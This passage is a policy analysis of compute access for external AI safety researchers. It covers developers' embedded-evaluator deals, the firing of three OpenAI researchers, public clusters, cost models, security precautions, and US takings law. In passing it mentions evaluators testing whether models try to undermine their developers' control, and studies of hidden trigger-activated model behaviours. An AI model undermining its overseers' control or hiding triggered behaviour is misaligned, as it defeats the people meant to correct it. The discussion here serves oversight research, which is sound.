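More recently, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its own models adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for this. The figure applies only to that work and none of the compute goes to outsiders, so the system doesn't fulfill the 2023 pledge. But it shows that a developer can find substantial compute for safety when it has a strong enough reason, in this case a series of incidents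 involving its own agents.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". By December both companies had signed up evaluators, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

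These terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic is also developing three tiers of access, the closest voluntary equivalent to a graded scheme. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

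The researcher in the example would probably be a poor fit for any of the three tiers. The first would let the company block her paper. Even in the third, she might struggle to interpret a model's internal activity without knowing the architecture. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators, so she would have to persuade the company that her question was worth its time.

OpenAI's programme is broader but shallower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

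- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed access, it can set its own priorities and run experiments to draw out failures. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- **Apollo** will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
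- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI has promised to give Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Like the "adequate" budgets in the EU's Code of Practice, the promised compute has no stated amount, but the commitment shows that a developer can agree to run outsiders' experiments without a law requiring it.

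Critics think the rest falls well short of what Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed, as Mother Jones points out. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but this detail comes from OpenAI itself.)

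OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It seems fair to say, as the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) does, that the company chose good partners for valuable work but still didn't keep Altman's promise.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. It can explain publicly what it wasn't able to assess, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

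It is too early to judge the results. If the pilots started when the organisations announced them, Transluce's would end around the new year and Apollo's in March 2027.

### The dispute over three dismissals

Voluntary access also depends on employees who are willing to help outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

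The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

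OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

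Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true if the company had strict disclosure rules and the researchers thought their work with METR required them to share more.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Their worst fear didn't come true, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, though it was narrower than METR wanted.

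A mandate could reduce the risk of another such dispute without taking a side in this one. It could list what employees may tell an approved researcher and protect those who stick to the list. Under a voluntary arrangement, an engineer may not know whether answering a researcher's question is part of her job or could get her fired.

### Public clusters

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the best-known American source of public compute for research. It is a pilot programme that combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s in August 2025.

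Researchers in every field share that capacity with teachers, nonprofits and some small businesses. A 1% share for AI safety would be about 440,000 accelerator-hours a year, enough to do the eighteen-run experiment about 25 times. Nagar and Eaves think the resource is probably too small for the country's researchers. According to Hyperdimensional, the task force that planned the resource estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

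Some of the government's machines are also unsuitable. Hyperdimensional notes that Frontier, a huge supercomputer in Tennessee, runs simulations well but lacks the hardware to train the largest AI models efficiently. A researcher fine-tuning a large language model could be better off with a modest number of recent AI chips.

Academics can use Europe's shared supercomputers free of charge through EuroHPC, a programme with a budget of about €7 billion from 2021 to 2027. Companies can use them too if they commit to publishing their results. This condition is a precedent for the similar publication rule that the AI Futures Project wants for safety compute.

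State programmes would add less for now. New York's Empire AI serves the state's leading universities, and California's CalCompute is still only the subject of a report. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that state clusters would favour local researchers and compete with one another for scarce chips, so the federal government should build a national cluster instead. That objection is reasonable if all fifty states build clusters, but it is a weak reason to reject the first few if Congress doesn't fund a national one.

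All these programmes can support fine-tuning open models and training small models from scratch, but none provides the weights of a closed model.

### Experiments on open models

Open weights don't help much if nobody in a university department knows how to run them. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, explains that models with more than about 100 billion parameters are out of reach for most academics in practice because of the hardware and engineering required. To address this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the National Science Foundation, hosts large open models for many researchers to share, with Llama 3.1 405B as one of the intended examples.

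Researchers send in code that reads or changes a model's activations while it runs. They can also compute gradients and fine-tune the model without their own copy of the weights. This covers nearly everything in Tier 3 of the illustrative schedule, but for open models. The researcher in the example could use this access to develop her probe for the hidden behaviour before asking a company to run it on a closed model.

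Bau hoped that companies would eventually host their own closed models on the same system, with limits on how much data users could download. He described this in his memo only as a long-term vision, and no closed model is known to have been added since. The obstacle is probably more commercial than technical, because a developer willing to let outsiders inspect its model's internals can already build such a service.

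### Buying compute with donations

Philanthropy can pay for much of the compute that outsiders need. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (CNBC 2026), compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. If METR spent all of the new money on chips at $3 an hour, it would get about 24 million accelerator-hours but have none of that money left for staff to use them. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and skilled people may be harder for such groups to find than chips.

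Nardo is optimistic that donors could also cover rising prices if developers sold access to their best models without a markup. She suggests that philanthropists who expect to spend most of their money on compute should invest in compute now, so that their funds would grow if its price rose.

Donations can also make evaluators more independent, because an evaluator who depends on a developer for income has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator who depends on a developer only for access still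 has some reason to go easy on it, though a weaker one, and donors can't do much about that.

| Source | What it can support | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' free credits | Large-scale prompting of released models | Study of a closed model's internals |
| Embedded evaluation | Agreed questions about closed and unreleased models | Questions that the company or its chosen evaluators don't want to pursue |
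| NAIRR and EuroHPC | Fine-tuning open models, training small ones | Any study of a closed model's weights, training at frontier scale |
| CalCompute | Nothing yet | Any current study |
| NDIF | Reading and changing the internals of large open models | The same work on closed models |
| Donated money | Renting chips, hiring researchers, paying for an API | Operations that developers don't sell |

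If researchers can usually find money for machine time, a law could require developers to run approved experiments on their closed models but let them charge for the chips. A donor or a public grant would then pay for the 17,700 hours, and the developer would lose much less than if it had to provide them for free.

The law would still have to control the price. A researcher can run an experiment on Llama with whichever cloud company is cheapest, but only one company can sell her time on a closed model, and it may not want to sell it.

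## What would a mandate cost, and what risks would it create?

The cost to a developer depends on how much machine time it must give up and what it would otherwise have done with the chips. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 accelerators would give up 43.8 million accelerator-hours a year under a 5% share and 219 million under a 25% share. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per accelerator-hour, the smaller share is worth $88 million to $131 million a year and the larger one $438 million to $657 million. Actual rents vary with the chip and the length of the contract.

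### Rent and lost revenue

A developer would lose roughly this much if it could rent replacement chips, but it might not find any. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute, and that extra compute bought at short notice usually costs more. A developer that can't rent replacements loses whatever the chips would have earned.

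The lost revenue could be much more than the rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar of that spending. If the hypothetical developer earned as much per dollar, and an hour of compute cost it about the market rent, taking the 5% entirely from paying customers would cost it $600 million to $900 million a year in revenue. This estimate is on the high side, because the last hours a company sells probably bring in less than the average.

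At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went on paying customers. Across all its compute, the company earned $2.08 per dollar spent in the second quarter. Cutting every use of compute by 5% would therefore cost the hypothetical developer $180 million to $270 million. If the developer took the whole share from research, it would lose no revenue at first, but its progress would slow later.

The cost also depends heavily on whether the developer's own safety research counts towards the share. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic put 6% of its research compute into safety in one sample week in July. Research takes roughly two-thirds of the company's compute, so safety took about 4% of the total. If a 5% floor counted this work, Anthropic would have to add about one percentage point and bear any losses from publishing the results. If the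 5% had to go to outsiders, the company would have to provide all of it on top of its own safety work, at a cost of about $450 million every six months, based on its spending in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss in the same period was $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### How much outsiders could use

The hypothetical 5% amounts to 5,000 chips running continuously, about as many as the whole NAIRR pilot had in 2025 for researchers in every field. It would cover about 1,750 full Tier 2 allocations under the illustrative schedule. If each project occupied two people for a year, outside groups would need 3,500 researchers to use all the allocations. For comparison, METR has fewer than 50 staff. No known survey measures how many hours outside safety groups could use, but they would probably struggle to use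 5% of one large developer's compute well, let alone several developers'.

Outside researchers could use more compute if AI agents ran most of their experiments, or if more of them trained large models from scratch. They might also hire more people if they could count on having the compute. Still, it would make sense to start with a much smaller reserve. A reserve of 0.5% would cover about 175 Tier 2 projects and be worth $9 million to $13 million in rent. Support staff could cost as much as the chips. If one engineer could support ten projects and cost $500,000 a year (both guesses), the developer would spend about another $9 million on staff.

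So a right of access for outsiders could be fairly cheap. A large floor for safety research in general would not be.

### Whose work should give way

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models where extra safety compute should come from. In the model, a developer divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research while AI systems advance from automated coding to beating top human experts. Taking chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking chips from capability research delays better models, which also hurts customers but gives safety researchers more time before each model arrives.

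Gan's main case assumes that the developer can hand its research chips to customers once it no longer needs them for research. In that case, compute for extra safety work should come from customers unless capability research takes more than about 64% of the total. Above that level, losing one percentage point slows research so little that the compute should come from research instead. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should slow capability research to free compute for extra safety work. However, that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below the threshold.

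In Gan's scenario, a developer raises safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its compute by taking compute from customers, who lose 11.5% of their services during this period. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the developer does more of the safety work early. These figures aren't forecasts, since the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of that group's guesses.

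The assumption about diminishing returns matters more for a mandate. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% then speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If this is roughly right, the first few hours of compute a mandate provides are worth far more than the last few. The model doesn't distinguish between staff and outsiders, so it can't show whether outsiders would use those hours better than staff would.

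### Stolen weights and leaked secrets

In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is an obvious precedent for developers to cite, and Hurel and colleagues use it as their example of accidental exposure. But Meta had sent out copies of the model, which the illustrative schedule doesn't require because its researchers work on the developer's machines.

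Copying a model by training another one on its answers is harder to prevent. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's model, using large-scale automated queries. Any customer with an API account could try the same thing, so Tier 1 adds little to the risk. Leaks of training secrets are a bigger worry in Tiers 3 and 4, since a researcher could remember a useful idea and share it elsewhere.

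Attackers could also reach a developer's systems through the outside researchers. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, and used them to take those companies' customer data. A university laboratory could be a similar weak point, because it probably has worse security than the developer. Still, developers already give access to thousands of insiders, who could also steal. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with taking trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Admitting 50 vetted researchers to a company of 5,000 would give its security team 1% more people to monitor.

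### How to let researchers in safely

Developers can reduce these risks a lot, but each precaution makes research slower or less private.

| Measure | How it reduces risk | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| On-site room | She uses the company's computers, with no outside connection and no phone | Travel, fixed hours, and no access to her usual tools |
| Remote execution | Her code runs beside the weights and only the results come back | Slower debugging, and less freedom to explore |
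| Logging | Security staff can spot unusual requests and trace a leak | The company can see what she suspects |
| Output review | Someone checks for secrets before files leave | Delays, and a chance for the company to interfere |
| Vetting | The company or a public body screens out people with risky ties or poor security | Weeks of waiting, personal questions, and possible exclusion because of nationality |
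| Expiring access | Old accounts stop working | A rushed finish if the experiment runs late |

Remote execution is probably the most useful of these, especially with a cap on how much data can leave. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at its original precision. A researcher who could export 100 megabytes a day would need 22 years to copy out a model of that size. Several people working together would be faster, and a compressed copy would be smaller, but the company would still have plenty of time to notice.

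The cap would also hinder honest research. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers at every layer, so recording one layer's activity over a million tokens produces about 33 gigabytes. The researcher in the hidden-behaviour example could work within the cap because she only needs her probe's scores. More exploratory work would have to stay on the company's system.

A cap on how much data can leave the secure system can't stop design secrets from leaking, because a valuable one might fit in a paragraph. Someone therefore has to review whatever leaves. If each review took two working days, a researcher who needed 40 rounds of results would lose about four months to waiting. It would be better to let researchers see intermediate results inside the system straight away, and to review only what they want to take out or publish.

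If the company learns from its logs that a researcher suspects a certain phrase triggers unwanted behaviour, it could train the behaviour away and announce that its model has no such problem. That might be good for users, but it would spoil her study. Her fixed copy of the model would preserve the evidence. A rule could also restrict the logs to a security team that may share them with colleagues only if it suspects a breach.

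With these precautions, the risk of theft seems a weak reason to refuse access in Tiers 1 and 2. It is a stronger reason for caution in Tier 3, where a mistake in the researcher's sandbox could expose the weights, and stronger still in Tier 4. Even there, it is a reason to admit fewer people and use more secure rooms rather than refuse all access.

### Models with fewer safeguards

Some studies need a model with its filters off, which would also be useful to criminals. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, claimed to have made it by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B, a small open model, on data about malware. Criminals can also do harm without special permissions. Anthropic has disclosed that a criminal used its coding product, Claude Code, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

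Keeping researchers out wouldn't keep AI away from criminals, who can already use GPT-J. But a frontier model with no filters would be far more useful to them, and some applicants may not be who they claim to be.

The developer can limit the danger by turning off only the filters that would block the study. The researcher in the example has to see insecure code, but she has no reason to ask about viruses that infect people, so the biology filters can stay on. The developer can also keep unrelated filters on for fine-tuned copies, which could otherwise lose their safeguards by accident or by design. It can watch for requests unrelated to the project and delete the copies when the project ends.

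This works less well when the dangerous output is the data, as in a test of how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Leaving these studies to a few specialist organisations and governments would be reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to Tier 1 or to the compute-only grants.

### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Any reserved share of compute could speed AI progress, even if nobody outside the company sees a closed model. At the AI Futures Project's assumed ratio of one to five, a 0.5% reserve for outsiders would help capabilities about as much as another 0.1% of compute. That seems a minor concern, but a 25% floor would have 50 times the effect.

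Gan examined how much it would matter if a regulator had to set the shares before knowing how safety research works. He tried 13 possibilities, varying things like how productive the research is and whether it still applies to stronger models. When safety research had no effect on capabilities, the regulator's uncertainty added less than 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. When it did have an effect, the uncertainty could add 5.9 points in his main case. This is because customers lose less when a developer does more safety research if that research also improves models, so a regulator who knew this would have required more.

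In this exercise, learning how much safety research advances capabilities is more valuable than learning how productive that research is. This result supports the AI Futures Project's plan to begin with a small share.

Outside researchers may have less reason than a developer's staff to advance capabilities, since they don't have a product to improve. But some hope to be hired by a developer or to start their own company. A panel could turn down proposals that look like product development, though it would sometimes misjudge them.

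### When subsidised compute fails to make models safer

Governments could pay for safety compute, as IFP suggests they do for developers' alignment teams, instead of requiring developers to provide it. Whether this helps depends on what developers do with the money they save.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a related question, which is how the price of compute affects safety when developers are racing. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

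performance: p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety: s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> ÷ p<sup>θ</sup>

X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of compute that go to performance and to safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so the probability that it avoids one is s ÷ (1 + s). A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and everyone loses if there is a disaster.

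If a developer buys twice as much compute and divides it in the same way, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by about 19% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, they get about 16% worse, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. More generally, cheaper compute makes two identical developers less safe whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β.

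Nobody knows the real value of θ, so the model can't show whether cheap compute is dangerous today. The model also leaves out staff and treats the race as a single decision. Jensen and colleagues checked most of their claims by solving the model at many test points rather than proving them.

In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, quevivasbien summarises follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu that compares several policies. Roughly speaking, a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety works better than an unrestricted one. But it can be much less effective than a penalty for falling short of a required level of safety, or a subsidy that a developer gets only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach that level.

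Jensen and colleagues' equations suggest that a safety-only subsidy could fail in two ways. Suppose a developer already plans to spend 40 million hours of compute on safety and the government gives it ten million free. It can pay for the other 30 million, do the research it had planned, and keep the savings. The gift doesn't change what one more hour would cost or achieve, so the developer has no reason to do more. A discount on every hour avoids this problem, but it also leads the developer to spend more on performance, because cheaper safety makes disaster less likely and winning the race more valuable. If θ is high, that could undo part of the safety gain.

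Outside access avoids some of this, because METR or a university isn't trying to win the race. But a developer could still respond to a mandate by cutting its own safety team and pointing to the research outsiders do on its chips. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum for the company's own safety work and requiring the outsiders' hours on top of it.

### Filling the quota

A company that must devote a quarter of its compute to safety may run out of good ideas long before it has used that share. The easiest way to comply would then be to train the same model repeatedly with small changes. These experiments might be real safety research, but their results would be too minor to justify the electricity.

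There is no known evidence on how often mandated compute would be wasted. Waste seems more likely under a large minimum that the developer's own staff must use than under a small reserve that outsiders must apply for. Outside researchers will complain if they get too few hours, but a company that wastes compute set aside for its own staff faces no such complaints.

If the law let the developer take back any hours that outsiders don't use, the developer would have a reason to make applying slow and unpleasant, since discouraging researchers would free up chips for its own use. To avoid rewarding this, the law could return only the hours for which there were no suitable applicants, and carry over any that went unused because the developer was slow to approve or set up a project.

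### Depending on the company you criticise

Free compute can make researchers reluctant to offend the company that provides it, even if the company never threatens them. A mandate helps because researchers with a legal right to compute hours, protected by a panel, depend less on the company's goodwill than those who rely on voluntary credits.

A mandate would not remove researchers' dependence on the developer, even if everyone acted in good faith. After two years of writing code for one developer's system, a researcher may not be able to move her work elsewhere. She relies on the company's engineers to fix her failed computing jobs, which they can do quickly or slowly. She may also want to work for the company one day.

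Compute-only grants, which researchers can use anywhere, make them less dependent on the developer. Access to closed models can't be portable, so dependence is worse in the deeper tiers and worst for those who work inside the company. A reasonable safeguard would be to let a second team repeat important studies, preferably one that has no current project with the same developer.

### Burdens on smaller developers

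The fixed costs of a mandate would be less fair to small developers than the percentage share, which takes more hours from a large developer than from a small one. A secure room, a review team and a remote-execution system could cost a new company almost as much as they cost OpenAI. If those came to $9 million a year, they would add 9% to the spending of a developer with a $100 million annual compute budget. They would add about 0.05% for Anthropic, based on the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in six months.

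The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act already sorts developers by revenue and spending. Smaller companies could also share a system built by a public body. But an exemption might bring smaller developers closer to the leaders. Jensen and colleagues find that if it is hard enough to make a capable model safe, helping the weaker developer catch up can be bad for safety, because two evenly matched rivals have more reason to neglect it. For a 0.5% reserve, this effect would be tiny, and the case for sparing small companies the paperwork is much stronger than the case against an exemption.

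Startups that build products on a frontier model could also be harmed. If a developer met a large minimum compute requirement by serving fewer customers, it could raise prices or tighten usage limits, and small customers would have the least power to object.

Competition also gives developers a reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the company needs a steady stream of new models to stay competitive. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators on its own but wants other steps to slow frontier development to apply to the whole industry. A company that gave up 5% of its chips voluntarily would lose ground to rivals that didn't, which a requirement covering all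 of them would prevent.

### Losing ground to China

A US mandate wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so American companies could lose some of their lead. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much. In the scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and capability research uses half of all compute. Research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses, and the supply of compute keeps growing. If the whole safety share came from capability research, the delays would be:

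| Share taken from capability research | Delay over an 18-month period |
|---|---|
| 0.5% of all compute | Under 2 days |
| 5% | About 18 days |
| 25% | About 4 months |

A 25% share that came entirely from research could therefore use up half or more of the four-to-eight-month lead the AI Futures Project estimates. This is a serious objection unless the government wants a slowdown. A small reserve for outsiders would barely reduce the lead. These figures depend on the square-root assumption, and research might respond more strongly to compute than that.

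The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown, and argues that it would shrink the American lead less than it seems. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. American developers are also far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so if they rush to build a much more capable model, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. And if China started to catch up, American companies could speed up again.

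That argument is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time to improve their security. It also makes leaks from deep access more worrying, because a stolen set of weights could give away far more of the American lead than 18 days of slower research. Anyone concerned about China should therefore care more about who gets into Tiers 3 and 4 than about a few million accelerator-hours. Publication needs care for the same reason. A paper on how to detect hidden behaviours would be safe to publish and useful in both countries, but one that described a developer's best training methods would help every competitor.

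## Could a government lawfully claim time on privately owned clusters?

A government could probably claim time on a private cluster lawfully if it paid a fair price or offered something the developer wanted in exchange. In the United States, requiring developers to set aside time for free would be much riskier legally, even at 0.5%, because the Constitution can require compensation for a very small taking. European law gives legislators more freedom. No court or scholar is known to have considered time on an AI cluster, so any argument must rely on analogies to cases about things such as cables, raisins and pesticide data.

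### Who would owe the time

Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies. Anthropic, for instance, uses machines that belong to Amazon and Google. A law could put the duty on the developer, the cluster's owner or both.

| Who owes the time | What a researcher could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Machine time and use of the closed model | Its rental contract may forbid outsiders on the machines |
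| Cluster's owner | Machine time for open models or small ones of her own | The owner can't open a customer's model, and many of its customers have nothing to do with frontier AI |
| Both | Machine time and use of the closed model, with the owner's cooperation | The law may count the same chips twice |

For research on closed models, binding the developer makes most sense. Amazon could give the researcher in the hidden-behaviour example all 17,700 hours she needs, but it couldn't let her fine-tune a model that belongs to one of its customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes regulation that would apply to a company once its total yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a threshold. This test could count rented chips as well as owned ones, so a developer couldn't avoid the regulation by selling its data centres and renting them back.

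The owner would still need a smaller duty to allow approved researchers' jobs on the machines it rents out, whatever the contract says, but it shouldn't also owe a share of its own. If a developer rents 100,000 chips and the law requires 0.5% from each company, the two together owe 1,000 chips instead of 500. The owner would probably raise the rent to cover its half, so the developer would bear both shares.

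Clusters abroad are another reason to bind the company. Congress could make an American developer count its chips worldwide, but the law would have to say so clearly, because US courts presume that statutes apply only within the United States. If the law counted only domestic chips, a developer with 40,000 of its 100,000 chips abroad would owe time on 300 chips and would have a reason to build its next cluster overseas. The developer should be free to choose which cluster provides the hours, since some host countries may not let foreign researchers in.

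The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they trained them. The EU could fine an American developer for breaking a European access law, but it couldn't take over a cluster in Texas.

### Four Supreme Court cases

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment stops federal and state governments from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Some government actions automatically count as takings, so the government must pay however small the loss. In other cases courts use a looser test from *Penn Central* (1978). *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) lists the test's three factors: how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind an investment, and whether the rule has the "character" of a classic seizure. *TakeTok*, a law-review comment on bans of foreign web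 services, notes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on applying the test.

A 0.5% reserve would probably survive the *Penn Central* test, because the loss is so small. Under a per se test, which ignores the size of the loss, it would be unlawful unless the government paid. The dispute is therefore mostly about which test applies, and four cases are relevant to that.

In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, no matter how little space it uses or how much the public benefits. The case concerned a New York law that made landlords let cable companies install equipment on their buildings, normally for a one-time payment of one dollar. The cable on Jean Loretto's apartment building was less than half an inch thick and ran about 30 feet along the roof.

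*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered other companies' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that using data Monsanto had submitted while the law promised secrecy could be a taking. Using data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto then knew how the agency might use the data and accepted those terms to get its registrations.

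The closest case to a compute reserve may be *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices up, a federal programme made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The growers received any money left after the government sold the raisins and covered its costs, and in the second year there was none. The Court held that this was a taking, because the Constitution protects movable goods from seizure as much as it protects land. It accepted that limiting how many raisins a farmer could sell might cost him just as much without being a taking.

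California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was an automatic taking, even though the organisers came and went, because the state had taken the owners' right to keep people out. The Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections, and access required in return for a benefit such as a permit, would generally not be takings.

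### Taking the hours without paying

A developer would argue that a free reserve of computing time is like the raisin reserve in *Horne*, because the law takes a fixed share of the company's property and gives it to people the company didn't choose. *Cedar Point* also helps the developer, because it shows that even temporary access can be a taking.

The government could reply that the developer keeps its chips and the law only controls what they do for 0.5% of the time, which is more like a limit on sales than a seizure of raisins. It could add that a researcher who sends code over the internet never enters the property.

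In 1994 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that required telephone companies to let competitors install equipment inside their exchanges. The court thought that the rule would amount to a physical taking and that Congress hadn't clearly authorised it. The regulator switched to "virtual" co-location, in which the telephone company ran the equipment on its competitors' behalf. The case suggests that a guest researcher with a desk in the developer's building would raise a harder constitutional question than one who submits jobs remotely.

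But remote jobs still use physical machines. While the researcher's fine-tuning run is using 41 chips, the developer can't use them for anything else, and a court could well decide that this matters more than where she is working. If a law gave outsiders a fixed number of free hours, it seems more likely than not that a court would order the government to compensate the developer.

The AI Futures Project's floor might be safer from a takings claim, even though it is fifty times larger. Because donating compute is optional, the law would control how a company used its property without requiring it to give any to outsiders, so a court would probably apply *Penn Central*. A developer might still win, since 25% is a lot to lose, but it couldn't rely on *Horne*.

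Musser mentions two exceptions that might help the government. It sometimes doesn't have to pay for property it takes in an emergency, and states have more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. Neither seems to fit a permanent research programme well.

Taking part of a company would be a simpler case than claiming time on its cluster, because it clearly does more than regulate how a machine is used. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI producers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would violate the Takings Clause.

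### Paying for the hours

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property if it pays, so the main question for a paid reserve is how much the government must pay. Courts normally award market value, which may be more than the developer's costs. Suppose the government pays a developer $1.50 an hour to cover electricity and wear, and a court finds that the hours were worth $3. For the 4.4 million hours a year in a 0.5% reserve, the government would owe about $6.6 million more.

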